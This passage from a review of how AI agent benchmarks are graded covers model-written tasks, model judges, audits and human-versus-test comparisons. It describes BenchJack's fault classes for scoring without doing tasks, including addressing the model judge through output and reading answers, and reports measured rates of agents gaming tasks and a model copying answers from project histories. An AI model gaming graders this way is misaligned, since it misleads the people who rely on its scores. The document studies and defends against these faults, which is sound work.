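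At least one published example also seems to contain an error that the inspection missed. The instruction is to give a patient eye drops, but an examination reveals a faint glow, a sign of radiation poisoning. The manual prescribes anti-radiation medication for this, while the checks require "bed_rest" as the medicine. Unless another passage explains this treatment, an agent that follows the manual will fail.

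The solver's guarantee is therefore narrow. If the first search finds no conflict, no trajectory of up to 16 calls can pass the checks while breaking only the world model's conditions for the tools the checks mention. The solver doesn't check the rules against the manual, so it cannot establish that either version is right. GPT-5.4 writes both versions from the same passages, and they will agree if it misreads a passage the same way twice. BenchGuard, an auditing tool described in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), uses a language model to compare the text with the grading code, but that model can misread the text too.

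Tasks can also be inconsistent with one another, because each group of passages has its own world model. A laptop task from the purchasing manual has no check for an inventory lookup, but the monitor task has one. An agent that assigns a warehouse worker without checking the stock would pass the laptop task and fail the monitor task.

The solver also doesn't test whether a task resembles real work. In one airline task, a customer asks which payment methods are on file. The only check is that the agent retrieves the customer's profile, so the agent passes no matter what it tells the customer.

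### How agents did

Anand and colleagues ran six models five times on every task. All were small or inexpensive, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best agents would do. Qwen3.6 36B did best overall. Gemma 4 8B succeeded in about 48% of its runs and passed 35% of the tasks in all five attempts.

The scores for individual domains are unreliable because the published tables seem to label the domains differently. The cabin safety percentages fit a set of 63 tasks, but the benchmark has only 43 cabin safety tasks. The retail percentages fit a set of 57, the number listed for the airline domain. The researchers' conclusion that retail was the hardest domain may therefore apply to the airline domain instead.

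The runs produced 10,895 failed checks. In 76% of these, the agent had not made a required call, most often one to look something up. Another 20% failed because the agent made a forbidden call, and only 2% because it made calls in the wrong order.

In one retail task, a customer wants to swap an item, but the order can no longer be changed. Qwen3.6 looked up the customer, the order and both items, made no change, and passed all five times. Two smaller models looked up the order, tried to change it anyway, and failed every time. They deserved to fail, but the checks also require the agent to look up the items, so an agent that sensibly stopped after seeing that the order could not be changed would fail too. Some of the missing lookups behind the 76% may be harmless shortcuts like this.

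MANTRA's checks also cover only tool calls. In the earlier example of Ana's suitcase, they could not detect whether the agent had asked for her consent before charging her.

### Model-written tasks with model judges

Other benchmarks use models for both writing and grading. For *MCP-BENCH* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 104 tasks for 250 existing tools. The tools run on 28 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. The model looked for sequences in which one tool's output could be another's input, and wrote tasks around them. An automatic filter dropped tasks with low ratings for solvability or usefulness, and people also inspected the tasks.

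The model also rewrote each task as a casual request. In one, a camper asks for the three best campgrounds in Yosemite with showers and drinking water, the driving times from San Jose and a weather forecast. Tasks like this have no permanent answer key because closures and forecasts change.

Code checks only whether the agent's tool calls are valid and run without errors. o4-mini judges everything else on a scale from 1 to 10, using the original detailed task and the analysis of how the tools depend on each other. If o4-mini got a tool wrong when writing the task, it will probably make the same mistake when grading. In a test on 50 other tasks, three people rated their agreement with the judge's scores at an average of 1.43 out of 2.

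GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 0.749, and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, 0.428. These are not success rates. Valid tool calls carry a quarter of the weight and contributed more than half of Llama's score, although it scored only 0.26 for fulfilling the task. The judge's prompt also states that most runs should score between 4 and 6, so a different prompt could shift every model's score.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to study how changes to tools affect agents. DeepSeek-Chat wrote 201 tasks for 123 MCP servers and also graded the runs. Claude Opus 4.5 then modified the servers' code, for example by adding tools or rewording their descriptions. After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4's average score for fulfilling the task fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77.

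In one task, the agent had to find trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original description, it searched by city and found all the trains. A new description pointed to a separate tool for looking up station codes, and the agent searched for trains between only two stations.

These drops in score are more informative than the scores themselves, because a judge that is generally too strict or too lenient affects both versions. The judge also ranked runs on the different versions much as human experts did. Scores were also lower on real past versions of some servers, but this is weaker evidence that updates cause problems, since an older version may lack a feature the task needs.

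### BenchAgents: several agents and a developer

*BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of writing a benchmark among four agents, all based on GPT-4o. One plans the benchmark, another generates the test items, a third checks them and the last evaluates models' answers. A developer reviews the plans, code and prompts. The researchers used the agents to create 2,000 scheduling problems and 2,000 writing tasks, none of which involve tools.

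For the scheduling problems, code can determine whether a meeting is possible by trying every time slot. No such test exists for the writing tasks, so a model judges whether their requirements are compatible. It rejected 27% of the items as infeasible, sometimes because one requirement fixed a topic's position and another set a conflicting order of topics. On a sample of 50 items, the model's judgments matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

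The scheduling benchmark can also test whether models recognise an impossible request, because code can prove that no time slot works. Most models recognised these requests less than 40% of the time, while OpenAI's o1-preview did so about 70% of the time.

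## Audits that look for faults in the graders: the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and BenchJack

Most of the audits described so far examined one or two benchmarks, but two projects each searched ten benchmarks for the same kinds of fault. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is built around task validity and outcome validity. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further with BenchJack, a program that tries to score on a benchmark without doing its tasks.

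### How the checklist works and what it found

To find benchmarks that matter in practice, Zhu and colleagues went through the model announcements and technical reports of eight AI companies from January 2024 to March 2025. They added benchmarks that had won academic prizes and chose 17 that test agents. They then wrote 43 yes-or-no items, drawing on published reports of faults, established advice on software testing and their own experience. Ten concern task validity, such as whether every attempt starts from a clean environment. Another 20 concern outcome validity and are grouped by grading method. The other 13 concern reporting, such as whether the developers published the score of a trivial agent.

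They applied the checklist to SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their own design. These counts show that faults are common but not how much they matter, so the researchers also measured the effect of some of them on scores:

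| Benchmark | Work tested | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming jobs | Up to 100% for an agent that solves nothing |
| τ-bench, airline | Customer service | Up to 40% for an agent that solves nothing |
| KernelBench | Programs for graphics processors | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Operating a web browser | 28 points too low |

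The first two figures show what an agent could gain by exploiting the faults, while the KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from the work of real agents. KernelBench's tests varied the numbers given to a program but not the shape or memory layout of the data, so they accepted programs that would fail on other inputs. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had broken because live websites had changed since the benchmark's release.

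Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which some of them had built to test whether agents can attack vulnerable web applications. For one type of attack, the verifier accepted evidence of an attempt as proof of success, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. For another, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the team suspected a fault and found a shortcut in the environment. Closing it lowered success rates by 10%.

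The checklist's results depend on how thoroughly its users search for faults. The reviewers recorded that they had found no vulnerabilities in SWE-bench Verified or in MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and that the evaluation process was secure for both. BenchJack later got passing results on every SWE-bench Verified task and on 74 of 75 MLE-bench competitions.

### What BenchJack does

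BenchJack gives a coding agent, Claude Code, instructions for a three-stage audit. The agent works out how the benchmark grades runs, searches for known classes of fault, and then writes and tests a program meant to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program must use the benchmark's official entry point, cannot alter the benchmark beforehand, and may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

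Wang and colleagues derived eight classes of fault from earlier incidents:

- The agent and the grader share a machine.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The grader executes material that the agent supplied.
- The agent can address the model judge through its output.
- The grader matches text too loosely.
- The grading logic awards credit without checking the work.
- The grader trusts output that the agent could have altered.
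- The agent has permissions that the task does not require.

BenchJack reported 219 faults across the ten benchmarks. Most affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the number of faults says little about how vulnerable a benchmark is. The number of tasks that BenchJack could pass is more informative:

| Benchmark | Passed without doing the task | After one round of repairs |
|---|---|---|
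| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 |

Two of these results need qualifying. Wang and colleagues list Terminal-Bench with 89 tasks in their overview but report results for 241. On WebArena, the scripted stand-in for the agent's model also answered requests meant for the model judge. A real agent could not do that, so the count of 812 is probably too high.

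### What the repairs achieved

A second coding agent repaired the faults, and BenchJack then audited the repaired benchmarks. Almost all the original methods stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones. The number of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, WebArena, OSWorld and AgentBench. After three rounds of repairs, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each of these four remained vulnerable, and BenchJack could no longer pass any task in WebArena or OSWorld. Another auditor could still find faults that BenchJack missed.

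Some repairs would also penalise honest agents. One change to OSWorld gives certain tasks a score of zero whatever the agent does, because their expected answers came from the machine that the agent controls. On MLE-bench, BenchJack failed on only one competition after the repairs. The gold-medal threshold in that competition equalled a perfect score, and the new rule required a higher score, so an honest agent with perfect predictions would also miss the medal. Wang and colleagues measured how many tasks remained vulnerable but not how many correct solutions the repaired graders rejected. Running the reference solutions again would be a first check.

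### Possible scores and reported scores

BenchJack's results show that an agent could score 100% on SWE-bench Verified without fixing a bug, but not that any published score came about this way. BenchJack could read the grading code, was told to look for faults and could try repeatedly, whereas an ordinary agent is told to do a task and often cannot see the tests. Estimating how much gaming has inflated published scores requires examining the runs behind them.

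The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to a report cited by Wang and colleagues, the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%.

Measured rates of gaming vary widely. The judge in Harbor-Index found nine gamed runs among 1,414. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) used a different definition in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* and found higher rates. They traced the correct values in each agent's output to command results, files the agent had read or text it had typed. They classed a run as gamed if the task required a value to be computed and they could trace no computation behind it. A model judge usually confirmed this by majority vote.

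The method classed 4.5% to 12.1% of runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as gamed, depending on the model. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, the share ranged from 10.3% for Claude Opus 5 to 50.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures include runs that did not pass. Among the runs that passed on Agents' Last Exam, the method flagged 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

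"Gamed" does not imply an intention to cheat here, since a model might remember a value or work it out in its reasoning without running any code. The method misses some gaming. When Sediqin and colleagues planted correct answers in clean runs, the method flagged 36 of 38 values with no computation behind them but only 2 of 45 that the agent's code had written out. It also doesn't detect programs written only to satisfy the tests.

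The Terminal-Bench rates are far below BenchJack's 100%, but version 4.0's separate grading container had already closed many loopholes, so the gap doesn't show that agents avoid exploiting open ones. The rates also differ widely between models, so no single correction would make leaderboard scores comparable.

### Grading on a separate machine

The best-supported safeguard is to run the grader somewhere the agent cannot control. In BenchJack's second audit, repairs worked best when the grader read data produced outside the agent's container or process. The repairs to SWE-bench Pro moved part of the grading out of the container, and vulnerable tasks fell from 731 to 171. FrontierSWE still ran the agent and the grader in the same environment, and all 17 of its tasks remained vulnerable.

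Separating the grader from the agent does not help if the answers are available elsewhere. The repairs to MLE-bench removed the private answers from the agent's container, but BenchJack could still recover them from public data. Using a separate machine also does not fix tests that accept an incomplete solution.

### Control agents and second scorers

A do-nothing agent costs almost nothing to run and reveals tasks that give credit for no work, such as the refusal tasks in τ-bench. The checklist asks developers to publish a trivial agent's score, but the reviewers found no such score for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, τ-bench or WebArena. This control misses other grader faults. A do-nothing agent fails every task in SWE-bench Verified because of the fail-to-pass tests, yet BenchJack passed all 500.

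An agent that acts at random would show how much credit guessing earns. This is useful when the answer is yes or no or a small count, but random actions would almost never produce a working program, so a score of zero on programming tasks would be uninformative.

Deliberately wrong solutions are more demanding controls. For *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the checklist, wrote 147 of them for 24 invented tasks, such as booking a train journey or matching invoices to orders. A wrong solution might use outdated information or misreport a total. Each had to fail the check it targeted. The team also confirmed that the reference solutions passed and that an agent that stopped immediately failed. Four reviewers then looked for shortcuts and wrote alternative correct solutions to find checks that were too strict.

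The team ran 15 models on the tasks, then graded all 1,080 runs again with a separately written scorer, which gave the same result on task completion in every run. A comparison with the task descriptions led to three corrections in a separate check of whether evidence supported the agents' reports.

This is good evidence that the scoring code contains few bugs. But both scorers are based on the same written description of each task, so if the description were wrong, both would return the same wrong verdict. BIRD's two annotators similarly shared a misleading description of the school database. Each task has only one version, so a faulty description would affect every model's result on that task.

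### Re-checking saved runs

Sediqin and colleagues' method can be added to an existing benchmark without changing it. It checks four things about a recorded pass: whether rerunning the grader on the saved output confirms the result, whether the answer can be traced to a computation, whether the agent's closing claims are true, and whether five attempts at the task give consistent results. On Agents' Last Exam, 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions, as did 76 of 180 (42.2%) on Terminal-Bench.

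The other 57.8% of the Terminal-Bench passes were not necessarily undeserved. The most common problem was inconsistency, which affected 68 of the 180 passes. An agent that solves a task in three attempts out of five has earned those three passes, and pass^k already measures such inconsistency. The check most relevant to grading is the repeat of the original verdict, which could not confirm 24 of the 180.

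The consistency check is imprecise. In one set of repeated runs on Agents' Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had inconsistent results on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In another set, which used 50 of the same tasks, it had inconsistent results on 46.0%.

### Disclosure audits

Some audits examine what developers report about their grading. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate different failings, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Five of the 55 also had no ratings to compare for agreement.

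Three language models repeated the classification. They and Caban largely agreed on which measure each paper reported, scoring 0.834 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for several raters. They agreed much less, at 0.536, on whether the measure suited the study. This lower agreement weakens Caban's broader finding that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable measure, reported the measure incompletely or left it out.

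For a code-based verifier, a comparison with human verdicts on a sample of runs would be more useful than an agreement figure. Good disclosure doesn't guarantee a sound grader. MLE-bench met 12 of the checklist's 13 reporting items, yet BenchJack succeeded on nearly all of it.

### Multiplying the reliability of each stage

Caban also proposes a formula for the combined effect of faults at different stages of an evaluation:

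V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ measures how well the tasks represent the intended ability, V₂ how closely results with simulated users match those with real people, and V₃ how well the grader agrees with an independent reference. Each lies between 0 and 1, and values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 give a limit of 0.42. If the limit is 0.50 or less, Caban advises against using the score for important decisions without further validation.

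The formula assumes that faults at the three stages are independent, and Caban presents it as a heuristic, not a theorem. Caban worries that the limit may be too generous when models from one company write the tasks, play the users and grade the results, because shared biases can make each stage look better than it is.

The limit can also be too strict. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, 30 have a faulty task, 20 have an unrealistic user and 25 receive a wrong grade. The number of runs without any fault depends on how much these groups overlap:

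| Where the faults occur | Runs without a fault |
|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 42 |
| In the same runs as far as possible | 70 |
| Always in different runs | 25 |

In general, the upper limit is therefore the smallest of the three values, 0.70. The product is an upper limit only if the faults are independent or occur together less often than they would by chance.

Faults in real benchmarks depend on one another. For example, when τ-bench's simulated customer cuts off an agent that is about to make a forbidden change, the agent wrongly passes only because the task requires an unchanged database.

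Obtaining the inputs is even harder. Caban could not calculate V_total for any of the paper's five benchmark configurations. Three of the four benchmarks use only code for grading, so there is no second rater with whom to measure agreement. The fourth, WebArena, uses a model judge for some tasks, but no one has published a comparison of that judge with people.

Some of the V₁ values are doubtful too. For τ-bench's retail tasks, Caban uses 0.62, which comes from the 38% of airline tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 6% of retail tasks, which would make V₁ 0.94. With Caban's V₂ of 0.88, the product of the first two stages would then rise from 0.55 to 0.83. For SWE-bench, V₁ is 0.59 because additional tests changed 41% of the leaderboard, but the share of the leaderboard that changed is not the share of tasks that are faulty.

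A single product also doesn't show whether errors raised or lowered scores. OSWorld's value reflects broken tasks that lowered scores, while τ-bench's reflects false passes that raised them. Separate rates of false passes and false fails would show the difference.

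## The same agent runs graded by software and by people

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of human and automatic grading on SWE-bench Verified, which relies on the projects' own tests.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

METR recruited four maintainers of projects in the benchmark: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) that AI agents had written for 95 issues. The agents used five models, from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

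The maintainers saw each patch as a pull request in a private copy of the project, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch, although the style could reveal this. They were free to ignore missing tests, because the agents had not been told to include any.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and this time they accepted only 68%. Most of the others came close, since the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptance on average. METR concludes that the final decision is partly subjective, and adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

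adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

If the maintainers accept patches for 34% of the issues a model attempts, its adjusted rate is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rates. The adjustment divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, so the 10.7-point difference between these gaps implies an average acceptance rate of about 23% before adjustment and 33% after. The average test score was therefore about 58%. Of the patches that passed the tests, the maintainers accepted about four in ten, or nearly six in ten after the adjustment.

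The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches by agents as often as good patches by people. It also depends on only 47 human patches, so the true human rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large at either end.

### Why the maintainers said no

Some rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, so they were ordinary false passes. In other cases, the program worked but the maintainers objected to the code's quality, for example because it did not follow the project's conventions.

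*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a quality problem that a test of the program's output would miss. The task was to replace scattered warning messages in a C++ project with calls to a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. In multi-line messages, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program prints the same text either way. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, only the first line of each of these messages will go to the new destination, so the project's maintainer treats this as a reason to reject the patch.

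In METR's comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Anthropic models.

METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, they reviewed 31 such patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). The sample was small and not random, and the true share could be below 1% or close to 20%. The result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, which found serious faults, mostly tests that were too demanding, in about 82 of the 500 tasks.

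### How far the result reaches

| Project | Maintainers | Average gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18 points |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23 points |
| pytest | 1 | 43 points |

All three projects show a gap, but its size may depend on the reviewer. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so strict personal standards could explain the larger gap there.

METR does not conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every proposed change. Because the issues were old, they might also have recognised some of the human patches.

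The models are old too, and it is unclear whether the gap has grown or shrunk since. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates (standard error 5.5), but METR calls the evidence for a trend weak. The difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that had led the field on release, and in scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

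The choice of grader greatly affects METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both estimates are imprecise because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but METR considers it well established that grading by tests gives a much higher figure.

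An earlier, smaller comparison had a similar result. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do what the issue asked. The staff estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix. The two comparisons' results are not directly comparable, because the human solutions to these issues changed over 500 lines on average, compared with 17 in the 2026 comparison.

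### Writing reviewers' standards into the grader

Lu and colleagues at the software company Cognition cite METR's experiments as a reason for building FrontierCode. Its graders check several things that maintainers look for but ordinary tests miss. For instance, the tests the agent writes must fail on the old code, as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests do. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much, and a model judge assesses style.

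FrontierCode also tries to avoid false fails. If an agent chooses a different function name from the one in the reference tests, a language model adapts the tests to the agent's program before running them. This removes a common fault of SWE-bench, but a mistake by that model could change the verdict. Before a task enters the benchmark, its author therefore tries to make the grader pass a deliberately wrong solution and fail a correct one that differs from the reference.

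Cognition reports an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but in its announcement it uses this figure for false passes in one place and for all wrong verdicts in another. The figure also comes from Cognition's own analysis. A comparison like METR's, with maintainers who had no part in writing the criteria, would be a stronger test.

### Failed runs on websites and desktops

Agents that use a web browser or a desktop leave a series of screenshots, which people can review. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures:

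| Benchmark | Work tested | Runs | Correct solution rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Copies of websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | Websites with images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Research on the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

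Dong and colleagues count the rejected solutions and the broken tasks together, which gives 23 wrong verdicts, or 15.3% (margin of error 10% to 22%). Only the 16 rejected solutions (10.7%) are false fails in the sense used here. In the other seven runs, the agent did not complete the task because the task was impossible.

In one false fail, a WebArena agent had to find recommendations of a single book among the top ten posts of a forum. It correctly listed all five, but the verifier rejected the answer. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, from another.

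The kind of error depends on what the verifier inspects. WebArena compares answers and page contents, and all its wrong verdicts marked correct answers as failures. AssistantBench depends on live websites, which can change and can block agents. WorkArena checks database records. The audit found no wrong verdicts in its 24 WorkArena runs, but with so few runs the true error rate could still be as high as one in seven.

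The 10.7% is a share of the recorded failures, whereas the earlier error rate b is a share of the successes. Converting one into the other requires the agent's score. Suppose all of a benchmark's passes are correct and 10.7% of its fails are false:

| Reported score | Fails in 100 runs | False fails | True success rate | Successes rejected (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 6 | 46% | 14% |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 20% | 49% |

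The same share of wrong verdicts would therefore nearly double a weak agent's score but add only 6 points to a stronger agent's. In practice, the share probably differs between agents, because an agent that rarely succeeds gives the verifier few correct solutions to reject.

The audit's labels are also uncertain. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model first graded all 150 runs. Two groups of people then graded 104 of them, including every run on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure. Of the benchmark's verdicts on these 104 runs, Claude marked 7.7% as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one group of people each marked 13.5%, and the other group marked 20.2%. When the two groups agreed, their verdict was final, and a majority vote decided the remaining cases.

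When the researchers removed the screenshots and left only the text records, GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. An audit that relies on text logs may therefore miss many correct solutions that were graded as failures. Dong and colleagues did not examine any runs graded as passes, so their audit cannot show whether these benchmarks underrate agents overall.

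### Sampling the runs on which graders disagree

People can review only a small part of a benchmark's runs, and researchers often concentrate on those where two automatic graders disagree. This finds errors efficiently, but it makes the raw results unrepresentative of the full set of runs.

*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to see the effect. Its benchmark, MiniWeb, has 369 tasks on 65 artificial websites, such as a map service and an online calendar. Two graders assess every run. Coded verifiers inspect the requests the agent's browser sent to the server, and a model judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, sees both the requests and the screenshots.

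The graders agreed on 93% of runs. To find out how often each was right, a person who had not seen the verdicts graded 120 runs, half of them cases of disagreement. The last column below scales the results up to all the runs from which the sample came:

| Graders' verdicts | All runs | Runs reviewed | Successes according to the person | Estimated successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,235 | 30 | 30 | 1,235 |
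| Both fail | 2,256 | 30 | 3 | 226 |
| Only the judge passes | 187 | 36 | 34 | 177 |
| Only the verifiers pass | 81 | 24 | 19 | 64 |

The person agreed with the judge in 34 of the 36 cases that only the judge had passed, and with the verifiers in 19 of the 24 cases that only the verifiers had passed. Most of the errors in these two groups were therefore false fails. There were also false passes, such as when one verifier accepted a run in which the agent had joined a meeting without the required passcode.

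Simply counting correct verdicts in the sample would give the judge an accuracy of 82% and the verifiers 65%. But disagreements make up half of the sample and only 7% of all runs. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues weighted each group by its true size, the judge's accuracy rose to 92.2% and the verifiers' to 88.9%. The unweighted figures make both graders look much worse than they are, and turn a gap of 3 points between them into one of 17. (The published counts for the 24 verifier-only runs credit the two graders with 26 correct verdicts between them, but correcting this would change the weighted figures by no more than 0.2 points.)

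Reviewing only disagreements misses every error that the graders share. In MiniWeb, these may be the most common errors. The person accepted 3 of the 30 reviewed runs that both graders had failed, which corresponds to about 226 runs in the full set. If that estimate is right, the agents' true success rate was about 45%, compared with 35% according to the verifiers. But the estimate depends on just three runs, so the number of shared errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to nearly 600.

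*VeriCUA* (2026) describes an audit with this blind spot. A model-based verifier contradicted the benchmark's label on 81 of 814 recorded runs from OSWorld, WebArena and AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The audit rechecked only those 81 runs, using a different model instead of a person.

### The Universal Verifier

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), mostly at Microsoft Research, describe a more elaborate model judge called the Universal Verifier in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. The judge, based on GPT-5.2, first writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone, so that it cannot fit the criteria to what the agent did. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones closely. Judging a typical run with 47 screenshots takes about 65 calls to a language model.

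The judge returns a process score, which measures how well the agent worked under the circumstances, and an outcome verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent finds the right product but cannot buy it because the shop requires a login, it can get a full process score and still fail on outcome.

The researchers compared its outcome verdicts with human labels on 140 runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. They did the same for two older judges that come with web benchmarks:

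| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

Giving WebVoyager's judge a stronger model mainly made it stricter, so it accepted fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones. The Universal Verifier almost never accepted a failed run but still rejected about a third of the successful ones.

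The developer had also used these 140 runs to improve the verifier over 32 experiments, so the results on them favour it. A second set of 106 runs, labelled by annotators from the company Browserbase, is a better test. The Universal Verifier accepted 8% of the failures in this set and rejected 31% of the successes. With those error rates, an agent that succeeds half the time would score about 39%.

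The choice of judge can greatly change a benchmark's result. On WebVoyager, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% under the original judge and 37.9% under the Universal Verifier. GPT-5's rate fell from 90.6% to 71.0%. The Universal Verifier's strictness probably exaggerates the difference, but much of it must come from failures that the original judge marked as successes.

### Mistakes in the human labels

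The Browserbase annotators graded each run twice, first on their own and then after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons. They changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, about one in six, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure.

One annotator described several such cases. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 meeting certain conditions. It set the filters correctly, so the annotator trusted the result, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car visible in the list. In another, the agent found the requested neighbourhood maps but never gave the user the list. The annotator had given credit for a sensible process without checking the last step.

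In these cases, the verifier had found real mistakes. But people may also defer to a detailed explanation when it is wrong. The researchers could have tested this by showing annotators some plausible but false reasons. Without such a test, agreement in the second round is weak evidence of accuracy. Kappa between the verifier and the annotators was 0.39 in the first round and 0.63 in the second. Among the annotators themselves, it was 0.57 in the first round. The first-round figures cast doubt on the claim by Rosset and colleagues that their verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with one another, at least for independent judgments.

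Rosset and colleagues also checked human labels in AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web runs graded by experts. One of their experts reviewed 30 runs labeled "success" and rejected 8. In one of the rejected runs, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. The agent's choice was clearly wrong, but the expert applied the team's own rules for success, so other rejections may reflect a different standard.

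The figure of 8 out of 30 is the share of success labels that were wrong. The researchers call it a "false positive rate", but that term normally means the share of failures that were labeled as successes. If the same share of success labels is wrong across the whole collection, a judge that applied the expert's standard perfectly would appear to reject 27% of the successes, and a more lenient judge would seem more accurate.

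### Why agreement varies so much

The highest agreement comes from AgencyBench, a benchmark of long tasks such as building a board game for a web browser in five stages. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENCYBENCH*, had four experts score 50 tasks and compared their scores with those of model judges. Kappa was 0.93, higher than in any of the comparisons above:

| Graders compared | Runs | Raw agreement | Kappa |
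|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWeb: two people | 111 | 93% | 0.86 |
| MiniWeb: model judge and a person | 120, weighted | 92% | 0.84 |
| MiniWeb: coded verifiers and a person | 120, weighted | 89% | 0.77 |
| Dong and colleagues: two groups of people | 104 | 86% | 0.59 |
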